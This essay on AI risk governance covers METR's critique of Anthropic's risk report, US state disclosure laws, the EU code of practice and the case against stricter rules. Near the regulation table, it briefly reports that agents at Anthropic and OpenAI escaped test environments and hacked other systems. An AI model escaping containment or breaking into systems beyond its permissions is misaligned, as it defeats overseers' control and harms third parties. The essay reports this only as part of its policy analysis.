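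In November, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Using internal data, METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

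Without outsiders, the public would have had only the company's lower estimate, so this is the kind of correction Saunders hoped for. But readers cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic withheld it because it might help other developers speed up too. That is a respectable reason, since publishing the evidence could increase the danger. With the evidence redacted, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only as long as METR stays independent of the companies that give it access.

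Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its findings. If an evaluator concluded that a release would do more harm than good, they could say so in a report, perhaps after a delay, but the company would still decide whether to go ahead.

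### What the law requires

In 2024 Saunders knew of no law that would prevent a company from releasing a Critical system. Two years later, it was still largely true that no law in the United States would do so. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it informed the White House "voluntarily", an official told Axios.

Saunders had supported SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic wrote about, and considered it the best attempt so far to check the companies' power to impose risks. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophe. This would have limited what they could do, though it is a weaker standard than overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

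California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that they will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and resembles the other two laws. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is also the first state law to require independent audits, which large developers must undergo every year from 2028.

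All three state laws require disclosure, but none sets an acceptable level of risk. A company could comply by publishing a framework that allows a 5% chance of catastrophe, following it, and reporting incidents on time. Audits make broken promises easier to detect, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework cannot object that the framework is too lax. Reporting deadlines can help prevent a catastrophe only if less serious incidents give warning of it.

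The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how. A company that signs the code has to define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and state in advance which tiers it would accept. It then compares its model with those criteria, adding a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not continue developing the model or release it. It also has to justify its decision in writing to the EU's AI Office.

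The code caps risk and requires a safety margin. In form, this is stricter than a duty to weigh risks against benefits, because benefits cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria, and the code does not specify where the limit should be. The AI Office can object to criteria that are plainly too loose, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

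OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company keeps a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| Rule | What it demands | Who sets the level of acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| US pathogen policy (2026) | No federal money for a banned category | The government, in words |
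| EU code of practice | Stop if the risk is unacceptable | Each company |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure and audits | Nobody |

The EU's rules may also cover only part of the risk. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so does not apply to such testing. If they are right, a company could have to justify the risk of selling a model but not the risk of building and testing it.

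Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody can establish how large it is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, combined with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from known threats. They also complained in March 2025 that the AI Act did not directly address extinction. The code of practice, published a few months later, partly meets that complaint by including loss of control.

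Lawyers disagree about the precautionary principle's legal status, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, so a government could dispute that it has a duty to act. A government that accepted the duty would still have to choose between a disclosure law, a cap and a test that weighs risks against benefits.

### The case against stricter rules

Strict rules such as the pathogen policy can prevent useful work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to pathogens. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the new policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds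 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that he would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training than take "the risk of prohibiting research" that could detect, prevent and treat disease.

AI safeguards have similar drawbacks on a smaller scale. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate security work for an attack. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Delay can also mean losing a temporary benefit. OpenAI says we are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage over attackers. If that is right, a regulator who took a year to approve a model might approve it after most of the benefit had gone. But the argument also supports releasing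 such a model to defenders first, which a good rule could allow.

The new policy's vague wording is a separate problem. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, told reporters that the policy could turn out too permissive or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious diseases. Scientists who cannot tell whether an experiment is legal may avoid it, particularly when they could lose federal funding for up to five years over a mistake.

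The same could happen with a law that required AI developers to show a "commensurate" benefit. A large company could hire lawyers to argue about the word, while a small one might give up a harmless project. A numerical limit would be clearer, but nobody can yet show that an AI system meets one. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting the requirement to the few companies with the most capable models, as the state laws and the EU's code already limit theirs. The companies' own rules are hardly more precise. OpenAI, for example, has to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means whenever a model reaches a threshold. Companies interpret their own vague rules in their own favour, which a regulator might not do.

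Governments also know less about AI than the companies do. They employ few of the leading researchers, and the strongest evidence about the dangers is often confidential. An official could therefore ban a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and the company might then use the approval as an excuse. Anthropic made a related objection to the Frontier Model Division, an office that SB 1047 would have created. It argued that the office's mandate was too vague, and that the office's "opinions or political agenda" might lead it to harm developers or hold back innovation. The legislature removed the office from the bill.

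Saunders thought the government's lack of expertise was precisely why it needed the office. The office could have recruited people who understood the technology and could speak for the public in high-risk decisions. It would have had no power to impose fines and would only have advised California's attorney general. Saunders thought Anthropic should have tried to improve the proposal or replace it with a better one.

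A new administration discarded the 2024 pathogen policy before anyone could learn whether it worked, so it is reasonable to fear political interference. That history is also an argument for passing disclosure laws first, since they do relatively little damage if lawmakers have misjudged the danger, and they give regulators experience with the evidence they would need for a stricter rule. But AI may become dangerous faster than regulators learn. OpenAI itself now wants governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. Officials could then assess a model without depending on the company's description of it, but present American laws would give them no limit to enforce if they found the risk too high.
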